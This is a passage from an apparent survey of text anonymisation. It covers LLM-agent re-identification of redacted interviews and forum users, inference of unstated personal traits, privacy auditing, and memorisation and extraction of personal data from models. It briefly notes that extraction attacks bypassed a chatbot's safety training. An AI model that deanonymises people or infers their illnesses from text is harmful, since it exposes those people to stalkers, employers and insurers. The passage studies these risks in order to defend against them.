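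An outsider would be unlikely to know some of the other facts. In one example, the attacker's three facts include two pressure readings from a heart catheter. Xin and colleagues also took each fact from the record itself, so the attacker's facts were always current and correct, and the patient was always in the dataset. The MedQA patients are characters in exam questions, so no real person's identity was at stake.

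The results are harder to dismiss for WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, where redaction reduced correct matches from 97% to 82%. Someone who knows three things that a friend discussed with a chatbot could probably find the conversation in a redacted release and read the rest of it. The teacher's colleagues are in a similar position with Text A.

### Agents with web search

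Someone who knows nothing about the writer has to find the auxiliary information first, which used to take an investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues gave this task to a language-model agent, a program that chooses what to search for and which results to follow up.

The test used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for people in technology, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the agent's answers could be checked. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and personal links. The agent then searched the web and either named someone or gave no name. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, which is relevant to the European legal test of whether a means of identification is reasonably likely to be used.

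These 338 people had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles that showed their real names. Lermen and colleagues say that such accounts are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones, since their owners may never have tried to stay anonymous. The 67% is therefore probably too high for people who are careful. The redaction was also lighter than a commercial filter would apply. It left in employers, universities and the names of people connected with the user, though a good name detector would have masked those names. The experiment is better as a demonstration of what an agent can do with a detailed profile than as a test of premise 2.

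Lermen and colleagues argue that the low rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people even if the 67% doesn't. That depends on how many of the attacker's targets can be found at all. They express precision, the share of named people who are correct, as:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the data the attacker searches. Among those targets, T is the share the attacker identifies correctly and F is the share for whom it names the wrong person. G is the share of targets with no match for whom it names somebody anyway. A hypothetical attacker has T = 0.60, F = 0.05 and G = 0.05. If every target has a match, its precision is 0.60/0.65, or 92%. If only one in ten has a match, its precision is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.005 + 0.045), or 55%, so nearly half the people it names are wrong matches.

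An attacker can limit wrong matches by naming someone only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posting histories in two and tested an attack that tried to match the halves. Even when only one target in 10,000 had a match, the attack could find about 9% of those who did, with 90% of its identifications correct. In a very large release, such an attack would expose a small number of identifiable people but leave most others unnamed.

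Re-identification gets much easier as the amount of text grows. In another Reddit experiment, the attacker had to match the two halves of each user's history by the films they discussed. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users whose halves had a single film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. A year of chats stored under one random code therefore gives an attacker much more information than a single message like Text A.

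### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out 24 scientists who seemed to discuss published work and used a language model with web search to look for the publications. Li found the publications of six scientists. Some were theses, which have only one author and therefore identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

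Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that their agent had named nine correctly and two wrongly. The agent refused or gave no name for the other 22. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so researchers judged both results by comparing each interview with a person's public record.

Both also concern scientists who talked about their research. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) ran attacks on all 1,250 interviews and, in most cases, counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. It found 43 matches, or 3.4%, with a higher rate among scientists than in the other groups. The 3.4% rate is a better guide to an average participant's risk than nine in 33, although a stronger agent might find more matches.

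Participants had different things to lose. Li notes that some doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, and that some described uses of AI that might break their employer's rules. When she reported her findings, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

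Anthropic's redaction was only partial, so these attacks don't show how well a standard filter would have worked. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, took 53 of the interviews that an agent had traced to a person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. They ran Presidio on the interviews and attacked them again with three models, which still re-identified 26, 27 and 40 of the 53. The filter may have protected fewer people than these results suggest, because Wen and Li found that the same transcript can produce different candidates from one run to the next. Some of the 53 might therefore not have been re-identified in a second attack even without the filter.

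Wen and Li got a similar result with 143 invented interviews, based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. They chose interviews in which at least one of their attackers had already identified the person. Masking with Presidio reduced the attackers' average success from 75.1% to 62.0%. It changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the interviews contained few names. Wen and Li explain that ordinary phrases gave people away, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time. Leaving such phrases in place is not a detector error, so premise 2 fails here even where premise 1 holds.

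### Removing nearly every name

The best recent evidence for removing identifiers comes from Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*. They combined thirteen detectors, including pattern rules, named-entity models and language models, and replaced any string that at least one detector flagged. They applied this method to 400 German hospital discharge letters, 1,268 court judgments, 5,994 news articles and other texts in English, Chinese and Arabic, and 58,636 emails from the energy company Enron.

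| Text | Share of people's names found | Share of other words wrongly altered |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters | 99.98% | 13.1% |
| Court judgments | 99.58% | 15.0% |
| News and other texts | 93.52% | 6.8% |
| Emails | 99.06% | 37.7% |

The emails provide the most informative test because the same people appear in many messages. The attacker tries to identify the person a message mentions by comparing the words around the name with the words around mentions of each of 3,697 known people in other messages. It ranked the right person first 71.98% of the time on the original emails and 0.93% of the time after the union replaced the identifiers with surrogates. An attacker that first trained on labelled examples reached 3.94%.

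The trained attacker still did 146 times better than chance, so the text retained some identifying information. But the fall from 72% to 4% makes it much harder to search a leaked mailbox for a particular person.

Maier and colleagues also tried an attack based on frequency. If one surrogate appears far more often than the others, it might stand for someone with a common name. The attack used a public list of name frequencies and recovered none of the replaced names. The only names it got right were ones the detectors had missed.

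Detection weakened when Maier and colleagues replaced a string only if at least two detectors agreed on it. The share of names detected in the emails fell to 83.1%, the number of names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attacker's success rose from 0.93% to 5.09%. Maier (2026), a blog post also called *The Text Beside the Image*, recommends spending money on finding more identifiers rather than on cleverer replacements. These leaks are evidence against premise 1 but do not affect premise 2.

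Based on the last column of the table, in a 100-word email with ten identifiers, the union would wrongly change about 34 of the other 90 words. That makes the emails much less useful to read or analyse. It also makes the result harder to interpret. The attack relies on the words around a name, so some of the protection may have come from changing ordinary words that a more precise filter would have left for the attacker to use.

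The discharge letters were damaged less, but they provide little evidence about linkage. After replacement, the untrained attacker identified nobody and the trained one did no better than guessing, but the attack had succeeded only 2.73% of the time on the original letters. Most patients appear in a single letter, and the letters use much the same words about everyone. Maier and colleagues had also inserted the names themselves, because the letters they received were already de-identified. Their method left dates in the text by design, and 9.5% of the letters also still contained an identifier of a type that it was supposed to replace.

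A final experiment compared surrogates with placeholders. A language model was given a document with one person's name replaced and had to pick that person from ten candidates, so random guessing would score 10%. On the court judgments it scored 99.5% with the original text, 34.0% with placeholders such as [PERSON], and 11.0% with surrogates. On the news and other texts it scored 63.0% with placeholders and 29.0% with surrogates. On the discharge letters, which are not public, both scores were close to chance.

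Maier and colleagues think the model had seen the public documents in training, so it could recall who a case was about and fill in a placeholder, whereas a surrogate gave it a conflicting name. Surrogates add little protection, however, because the method replaced the same strings in both versions. An attacker who realises the names are false can change them all to [PERSON] and recover the placeholder version. The 34.0% figure is therefore the more cautious estimate of what the judgments reveal, and it comes from text in which the detectors had found 99.58% of the names.

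### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the attacker has | Text | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | Three facts from the record | Patient descriptions from exams | 79% (92% before) |
| Lermen and colleagues | Web search | Summaries of Hacker News users' posts | 67% |
| Li and colleagues | Web search | 53 interviews already traced once | 49% to 75% |
| Maier and colleagues | Other emails in the same collection | Enron emails | 0.93%, or 3.94% with training (71.98% before) |

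The numbers in the last column don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in nearly everything else.

Maier and colleagues' email attacker compares patterns of words. It can't look anything up or infer that someone who negotiated a certain contract in a certain month must have held a certain job. An agent with web search can do both. The 0.93% doesn't measure how well the thirteen detectors would protect the Enron emails against such an agent, which remains an open question.

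The texts also differ in how much of their content appears on the public web. A scientist who describes a project has often published a paper on it under their own name. In Wen and Li's invented interviews, attackers confidently and correctly identified an average of 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer, field and publications together point to one person, while many actors share a film's credits. An illness usually has no public record, so an agent that read Text A could find the school websites but would have nothing to check the chemotherapy against.

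The filters also differed in strength. Presidio altered less than half a per cent of the characters in Wen and Li's interviews, while the union of thirteen filters altered more than a third of the ordinary words in the emails. A filter that aggressive would presumably have removed many of the project names and technical terms that identified the scientists, leaving much less reason to publish the interviews.

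Three of the four experiments in the table started with people who were likely to be findable: a patient known to be in the dataset, users who had linked to their own names, and interviewees an agent had already traced. The 3.4% for all the Anthropic interviews is the only figure here that comes from testing an agent with web search on an unselected group.

The results of Maier and colleagues are probably more relevant to a hospital that sends discharge letters to a contractor with no other data about the patients, and they support premise 2 reasonably well. The agent experiments are more relevant to a company that publishes interviews or long chat histories for anyone to download. For such a company, the premise fails for a minority of people whom it can't easily pick out in advance. Neither group of experiments includes a reader who knows the writer personally. The experiments by Xin and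 colleagues come closest to that case, and redaction made only a modest difference in them.

An attacker could also ignore the content and compare writing styles, a method that belongs with the evidence on what models retain from training.

### Conformal privacy auditing

A data holder can't learn from these studies how exposed a particular document is. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. For each document, the method produces a list of people that contains the true person with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The paper compares this list to a k-anonymity group, but the list depends on a specified attacker rather than on matching columns.

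The auditor starts with documents whose subjects are known, which a hospital would have. The attacker gives every candidate a probability for each document. The auditor scores each document by adding up the probabilities from the most likely candidate down to and including the true person. The lower the true person ranks, the closer the score is to 1. With n documents and an allowed error rate of α, the auditor sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 documents and an error rate of 5%, that is the 95th smallest score.

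Suppose the threshold is 0.90, and for a new document the attacker gives four candidates probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The running totals are 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. Only the first two totals are within the threshold, so the list contains two people. A hospital might decide to withhold or edit any document whose list has, for example, fewer than twelve people.

Huang and colleagues tested this on the same 1,268 court judgments that Maier and colleagues used. The typical list of candidates contained all 1,268 when the attacker knew only basic data about each case, but just one when the attacker had keywords from the case. Hiding quasi-identifiers as well increased the
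typical list for the attacker with keywords to four. The same redacted text can therefore be safe from one attacker and easy for another to re-identify. The other experiments suggest this too, but here the results are on one scale.

Huang and colleagues warn against treating the size of the list as a probability. In that last test, the list had four people, but the attacker's first choice was right 87% of the time. The list has to be longer than one because 87% falls short of the required 95%. The median length is 19 people when the requirement is 99% and one when it is 90%, so a holder could make a document look safer just by requiring more certainty. It would be sensible to report the attacker's plain success rate next to the list's size.

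The guarantee is also an average over documents, so it doesn't bound the risk for any particular one. It assumes that new documents resemble those used to set the threshold, and that the attacker stays the same. When Huang and colleagues set the threshold with one kind of attacker and tested it with a less informed one, the lists contained the true person 83.5% of the time instead of 95%. They advise repeating the calibration whenever the attacker's model, its instructions or the web data it uses changes. If a company has already published the text, a new calibration can show that the risk has grown, but the company can't retrieve the copies.

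## Inference of facts that the text does not state

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person that the text does not state. Re-identification means working out who the person is, and either can happen without the other. A colleague who recognises the writer of Text A, the physics teacher's message about chemotherapy, has re-identified the teacher but may have inferred nothing else. A chatbot company that reads the same message can infer that the account holder has cancer and probably lives in Britain, where schools break for half-term, without learning who that person is. Attackers can also use inferred facts to search for a person, so the two often occur together.

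Premise 3 is that text cannot harm a person if nobody can tie it to them. Attribute inference matters most for this premise because a company can act on an inference about someone without knowing their name.

### Clues that are not identifiers

Suppose someone posts this invented message on a forum in July 2026:

> It's mafting today and some idiot has parked across our tenfoot again. Haven't sweated this much since my exams, and we were the first year to do GCSEs.

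"Mafting" is a northern English word for uncomfortably hot. A tenfoot is a lane behind a row of houses, and few people outside the Hull area use the word. Pupils in England first sat GCSEs, the exams most of them take at 16, in the summer of 1988. A writer who uses both words and mentions being in the first GCSE year is therefore probably 53 or 54 and from Hull. The guess about Hull could be wrong, since people keep their vocabulary when they move.

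The post contains no name, number, address or date, so an identifier detector should leave it unchanged. In other posts, a detector would catch some of the clues about the writer. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) discusses one such post from a public dataset. Its writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and the price of karak (spiced tea), and remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The Industrial Area is a district of Doha, and the memory suggests an age of about 28 to 33. A filter might mask the district and the year, but the tea, the prayer and the roundabout would still suggest a city in the Gulf.

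### The 2023 Reddit experiment

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first comprehensive test of whether language models can infer personal facts that a text does not state. They labelled 520 public Reddit profiles, which contained 5,814 comments, with eight kinds of fact: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Nine models read the comments and gave three guesses for each fact. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left-hand lane.

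Staab and colleagues labelled the profiles themselves, and the Reddit users never confirmed the labels. The 85.5% figure therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, who could also see the names of the forums and use a search engine. The researchers chose forums where people tend to reveal such facts, and counted only labels they were fairly sure of. A model would probably learn much less about a typical Reddit user.

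They then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft's Azure service, which masked the locations, people, organisations, events, dates, ages and numbers it detected. That is broader than most identifier filters. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The effect depended on how hard the human labellers had found each inference, from 1 (easiest) to 5:

| Difficulty | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
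|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The anonymiser roughly halved accuracy at level 1, where users had more or less stated the fact. It also helped at level 4, where the clue was often something a reader could look up, such as a local event. It helped least at level 5, but correct answers there fell from nine to eight out of 13, which is weak evidence by itself. The results at levels 2 and 3, which are based on more data, also support the conclusion that masking helps less when the reader has to reason from context.

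### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models do better on this task, though the model matters less than one might expect. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the single-prompt method of Staab and colleagues on SynthPAI, a set of comments by invented users with known attributes. They also tested a system of four cooperating agents that collect posts, extract facts and resolve contradictions.

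| Fact | GPT-4, single prompt | GPT-5, single prompt | GPT-5, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Income | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |
| Location | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Occupation | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Sex | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the agents. However, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two methods on SynthPAI using GPT-4o and found almost no difference. The single prompt scored 88.7% and the agents scored 88.3%. The scoring accepts coarser answers, such as an age range that includes the true age, which may hide the advantage of a more precise method.

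Khan and colleagues also tested comments from 208 real Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex next to their usernames, after removing comments that stated these facts directly. The single-prompt method still got 92.1% of the answers right, under the same generous scoring. This is better evidence than the 2023 result because the users supplied the labels, although it covers only two facts.

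*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the most recent models in these tests, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in an agent system that also examines images and searches maps and the web. On posts by 50 invented users, the system got 71% of the 781 exposed facts at least roughly right, compared with 34% for a method that read only the text. Only 8% of the facts were stated explicitly, and 63.4% required combining several posts. The researchers planned the clues, so these percentages don't show how common each kind of exposure is on real platforms.

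These benchmarks mostly use unfiltered text. Du and colleagues tested filtered text by masking names, places, organisations, events and numbers in Twitter posts, then having agents profile the people who wrote them. With GPT-5, about 90% of the facts inferred about academics and doctoral students matched their public web pages, though this figure doesn't measure how many facts the agents missed. In unmasked Reddit histories, more than half of the facts the agents extracted were sensitive details such as health or family problems. Only 0.2% were explicit identifiers, so a perfect identifier filter would have left nearly all of the extracted facts in place.

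*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested anonymization on 144 European court judgments. A trained detector masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, but a model could still infer about two-thirds of the personal facts about all the people mentioned. When GPT-4.1 did the redaction, that share fell to about a third, but the text became somewhat less useful.

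The two-thirds figure needs some discounting because it gives facts such as a person's sex or position, which may be harmless in a published judgment, the same weight as any other. Some of the apparent inferences may also be memorized facts, since Maier and colleagues found that a model could often fill in placeholders in judgments from the same collection. Even so, a recall of 0.997 on identifiers is clearly a poor measure of how much a reader can infer.

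### RedacBench

A better test would measure what a reader can still learn from the redacted text. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) is a benchmark built to measure this. It contains 514 texts: 342 emails from Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 36 student essays. A language model and two human annotators broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, each a small piece of information a reader could take from the text. Some are implicit. For example, if the writer of an email mentions attending a meeting at a company, one proposition might be that the writer works there.

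The benchmark also has 187 policies that specify what to protect, such as instructors' names or investment details. A system receives a text and a policy and produces a redacted version. GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether each proposition can still be inferred. The security score is the share of sensitive propositions that can no longer be inferred, and the utility score is the share of other propositions that still can. If an email has four sensitive propositions and six others, and the system removes three sensitive ones and two others, security is 75% and utility is 67%.

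| Method | Model | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking words | GPT-5 | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| Masking words | Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% | 78.3% |
| Rewriting once | GPT-5 | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Rewriting once | Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| Rewriting twice | GPT-5 | 77.1% | 45.6% |
| Rewriting twice | GPT-5-mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |

Masking had a security score between 36% and 52% for all eleven models tested. The models had an advantage over an identifier filter because they knew the policy and could mask any word they thought relevant. Rewriting removed more of the sensitive information, but achieving the highest security score meant losing more than 60% of the harmless information.

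Text A shows why masking does poorly. If the policy protects health information, a system can mask "chemotherapy", but the text still reveals that the teacher is starting something after half-term and that the head must not know about it. A reader might guess medical treatment, pregnancy or a new job. To hide the treatment more thoroughly, the system would also have to remove the references to timing and secrecy.

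A filter can also protect privacy less well when it sees a text in pieces, as in a conversation. When Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-nano each text this way, its security score for rewriting fell from 64.1% to 55.2%. A detail that seems harmless early in a chat may become revealing after a later message, when the filter has already let it through.

The judge made few mistakes in Jeon and colleagues' checks, wrongly rejecting 1.45% of true propositions and wrongly accepting 2.62% of those whose evidence they had removed. The utility scores may somewhat overstate the damage from redaction, because propositions can overlap. In the published sample email, two of the ten propositions describe the same financing idea, so removing one removes the other. If only one were sensitive, correct redaction would lower the utility score. Most of the texts concern business or government, so the exact percentages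 may not carry over to private chats.

### Is inference itself a privacy harm?

These experiments show that readers can infer a lot from filtered text, but not whether the inference harms anyone. The argument that it does has three premises. First, people have a legitimate interest in limiting who learns certain facts about them, such as an illness. Second, this interest applies whether someone is told the fact or infers it. Third, people can use language models to infer such facts from text that its writers shared for other purposes. If all three are true, a company that infers that the teacher has cancer can harm the teacher even though the filter made no mistake.

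Contextual integrity partly supports the first two premises. Its norms concern who receives what type of information, and an employer who deduces a diagnosis still receives it.

One objection to the second premise is that readers have always inferred facts that a text does not state, and people who write in public know this. Similarly, a doctor on a train may notice a stranger's tremor and suspect Parkinson's disease, and few people would say that the doctor has violated the stranger's privacy.

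People who post online could once rely on nobody taking the trouble to infer such facts. Staab and colleagues took about 112 hours to label their 520 profiles, and estimate that a model does the work 240 times as fast at a hundredth of the cost. Du and colleagues' agents needed about 30 seconds and 59 cents per Twitter profile with GPT-4, compared with an hour for a person. Khan and colleagues studied real Reddit users who had written 450 comments on average, and traced each inference to a median of about 3% of the user's posts. An ordinary reader would rarely see those few posts together, but a program can read every post by every user on a site. The savings in time and money matter less for someone with a determined enemy, such as a former partner, who might have spent the hour anyway.

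**Base-rate guesses.** Another objection is that many correct inferences reveal little about the individual. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, 66% of the 1,057 users in the inference test were men, so always guessing "man" would be right 66% of the time. After the researchers removed messages in which users stated facts such as their gender, an open model guessed gender correctly for about 76% of users, but most of that accuracy required no information from the messages.

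Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, use a score that subtracts the initial guess:

leakage = (p − π) / (1 − π)

Here π is the probability a model gives the true answer without the text, and p is the probability after reading it. Negative results count as zero. If a model starts at 0.66 for "man" and reaches 0.80, the leakage is 0.14/0.34, or 0.41. For a fact like cancer, π is very small and Text A brings p close to 1, so nearly all of that confidence comes from the message. The base-rate objection is therefore strong for sex and other common attributes but weak for the rare facts that people most want to hide. Even for common attributes, it doesn't apply to every result. Zaman and Garimella's model had a weighted F1 (an average across the categories) of 0.86 for country, compared with 0.26 for always guessing the largest group. The paper is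 inconsistent about whether they removed place names, so part of that result may come from names that a filter would have caught.

**Wrong inferences.** A model that wrongly infers that someone has cancer reveals no secret about that person, but its error doesn't prove that the information is gone from the text. Duong and colleagues reversed the words that indicated a patient's sex, such as by changing "she" to "he". This misled the model about 74% of the patients, and the altered text got the best leakage score of all the versions tested. When they told the model about the reversal, the average probability it assigned to the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769.

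Wrong inferences can also cause harm directly. An insurer that mistakes a carer's questions for a patient's may raise the carer's premium, and the false terrorist alerts in *TransUnion* did similar harm. The errors also affect some groups much more than others. Zaman and Garimella's model mistook half the women for men and about half the Pakistani users for residents of other countries, often the United States or Britain. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. Its explanations treated technical skill as a sign that a user was male or Western, and current interests as a sign of youth. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models made similar mistakes about authors' ages, though it used only three texts, chosen to contradict stereotypes.

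The argument is therefore strongest in a narrower form than its supporters sometimes give it. An inference does little damage if nobody uses it or passes it on. But if it reaches the wrong person or affects how someone treats the writer, it can do as much damage as a disclosure, whether it is right or wrong.

### Legal limits on inference

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) point out that Facebook may be able to infer users' sexual orientation, race and political opinions, and that other companies have used Facebook data to decide who can get a loan. They propose a right covering high-risk inferences, which either damage privacy or reputation or are hard to verify but influence important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the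 decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and reliable. The person affected could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

This right would cover both the base-rate guess and the wrong guess, since the company would have to justify relying on either. A lender that inferred cancer from Text A would have to justify using a chatbot message at all, even if the inference were correct. The right would do little against a stalker or a curious colleague, who makes no formal decision to justify.

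EU law protects some facts that a text only implies. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as processing sensitive data under the GDPR, even though the declaration never mentions orientation.

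The deduction in that case was simple and fairly reliable, but the judgment doesn't settle how likely an inference must be before the stricter rules apply. If a plausible guess by a language model is enough, most long chat histories would count as sensitive data, which is close to Solove's objection that such categories can expand to include almost everything. The revealing detail was a name, which an identifier filter could have removed, but a man's declaration that still contained the word "husband" would have revealed the same thing.

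## Memorisation and the filtering of training data

In the experiments on re-identification and inference, the attacker had a text and tried to learn something from it. A language model can also expose people whose texts the attacker has never seen, because the model memorises some of its training data. Developers filter personal details out of a training corpus largely to prevent this.

Memorisation can mean several things. Suppose a developer trains a model on Text B, the clinic's page with a doctor's name, address and phone number. If someone gives the model the words before the phone number and it continues with the exact digits, that is verbatim extraction. If someone asks where the doctor works and the model answers correctly in its own words, it has associated a person with a fact. If the doctor has also published signed articles, the model may be able to recognise her writing and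 name her as the author of an unsigned one.

Researchers usually test verbatim extraction by splitting a training passage in two. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common version, in which the model receives 50 tokens and must produce the next 50 exactly. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of each correct token, so a model that reliably reproduces a long passage must give every correct token a probability close to 1. If each probability is 0.9, the model reproduces all 50 tokens about 0.5% of the time. At 0.99, it succeeds about 61% of the time.

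A model can easily complete some passages, such as a standard legal notice, without having memorised them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that a high success rate on training text can be mistaken for extraction, so researchers also need to know how well the model completes text outside its training data.

### Repetition and model size

During training, software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Training on a second copy of a passage moves the weights in the same direction again, while unrelated text moves them in other directions and can undo the change. A larger model has more weights, so it can fit an arbitrary string such as a phone number with less loss of accuracy in its other predictions.

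*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested these effects by training pairs of models that differed only in some inserted text. The insertions included invented biographies and appeared between 1 and 256 times. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised the insertions after fewer copies than models with 1 billion. For the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion. The finished model had forgotten insertions that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and it retained more than usual of those that appeared only in the last quarter.

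Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. A developer can dilute the data without a detector, but needs one to place it early, because the developer has to know which data is sensitive.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* also measured the effect of model size. It tested whether Pythia, a family of open models, would reproduce 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from its training data. When given the text that preceded each one, the smallest model reproduced 2.7% of them exactly, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6%.

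Much smaller models can leak far more after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, such as a company's own records. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) fine-tuned two models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on text containing phone numbers. When given the words that preceded each number, one model completed 33.5% of the numbers that had appeared once, and the other completed 44.8%. The second model completed more than 94% of the numbers that had appeared five times. This fits the finding on dilution, because each record makes up a larger share of a small dataset. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes therefore has more to gain from a good filter than a developer who removes one phone number from trillions of tokens.

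### What released models reveal

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The text included one person's full name, address and phone number, according to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022). In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that training a commercial chatbot to behave safely didn't prevent extraction. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises this research as showing that attackers could bypass such safeguards at scale.

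More recent models still retain long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and obtained near-verbatim text from copyrighted books. Popular books probably appear in many copies and quotations across the web, so this result is stronger evidence about the memorisation of heavily repeated text than of a private person's phone number.

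Associations between people and facts are much easier to find, at least for famous people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three current models on public figures, and they gave the correct gender and age more than 97% of the time. Two of the models also identified 14–20% of invented names as specific people, so a model's apparent recognition of a name is weak evidence that its training data contained anything about that person.

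Several researchers think that earlier work exaggerated the leakage of identifiers. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that prompts often contain most of the answer. They measure this with an overlap score:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

If a prompt contains the fax number 555 0142 and the answer is the phone number 555 0143, the two numbers share the first six of seven digits, an overlap of 0.86. A model that answers correctly may simply have copied the fax number and guessed the last digit.

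Luo and colleagues tested multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Prompts overlapped more with the items it got right than with those it got wrong, averaging 0.90 versus 0.50 for email addresses and 0.85 versus 0.18 for phone numbers. When they counted only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language. Prompts built around the person's name instead of the original text produced the right email address 0.06% of the time.

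Models also invent many personal details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* tested models trained on the Enron emails. A set of prompts produced about 1,632 email addresses, of which about 27 were real addresses from the training data. About 15 of 939 phone numbers were real.

These results come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, and larger models memorise more. A correct guess can also do as much harm as a memorised answer, since a stalker can use a working email address either way. But the distinction matters for filtering, because if a model can infer that Ana Ruiz's address is probably her name followed by her employer's domain, removing the address from the corpus won't prevent the guess.

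*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), a position paper, calls verbatim regurgitation overrated as a privacy threat, particularly for text that appeared fewer than four times in the initial training data. That seems right for isolated strings in a very large corpus, but it doesn't extend to fine-tuning, where a single appearance was enough for models to regurgitate a third or more of the phone numbers.

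### What filtering leaves in the corpus

A model can't memorise a string that never appears in its training data, so a complete filter would prevent verbatim extraction of identifiers. Filters for web-scale corpora are far from complete. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in the English part of C4, a filtered web corpus widely used for training.

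Large training datasets are too big for anyone to read in full, so auditors work from samples. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images with accompanying text from the web, by examining a random 0.1% of it for names, faces and other identifying information. Each item in the sample represents about a thousand in the full collection, so if auditors found 20 leftover phone numbers, they would estimate that the collection had about 20,000.

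Developers' documentation often gives little help in estimating how much personal information remains after filtering. Google's model report *VaultGemma* (2025) says the company filtered "certain personal information or other sensitive data" from a corpus of 13 trillion tokens, but it doesn't list the types of information or give a miss rate. Apertus's developers do list their pattern rules, which don't remove names.

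Filters that leave names in place preserve the association between people and facts. Each biography that Wei and colleagues inserted had nine details, such as a birthplace, a university, an occupation and an email address. A pattern rule would remove the email address but leave most of the other details attached to the name. Models that the researchers trained on reworded versions of each biography, instead of exact copies, could still supply the details. At high levels of repetition, the larger model was more accurate on questions that gave only the person's name when it had trained on reworded versions than when it had trained on exact copies. Removing duplicate documents is a common defence against verbatim extraction, but these results suggest that it does much less to stop a model from learning a fact that people state in different ways.

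A filter that masked every name would break many of these associations, but it would leave the model with little information about any public figure. Some associations might survive if the same story appears with the name in other documents, since Maier and colleagues' ten-candidate test suggests that models can fill in placeholders from memory.

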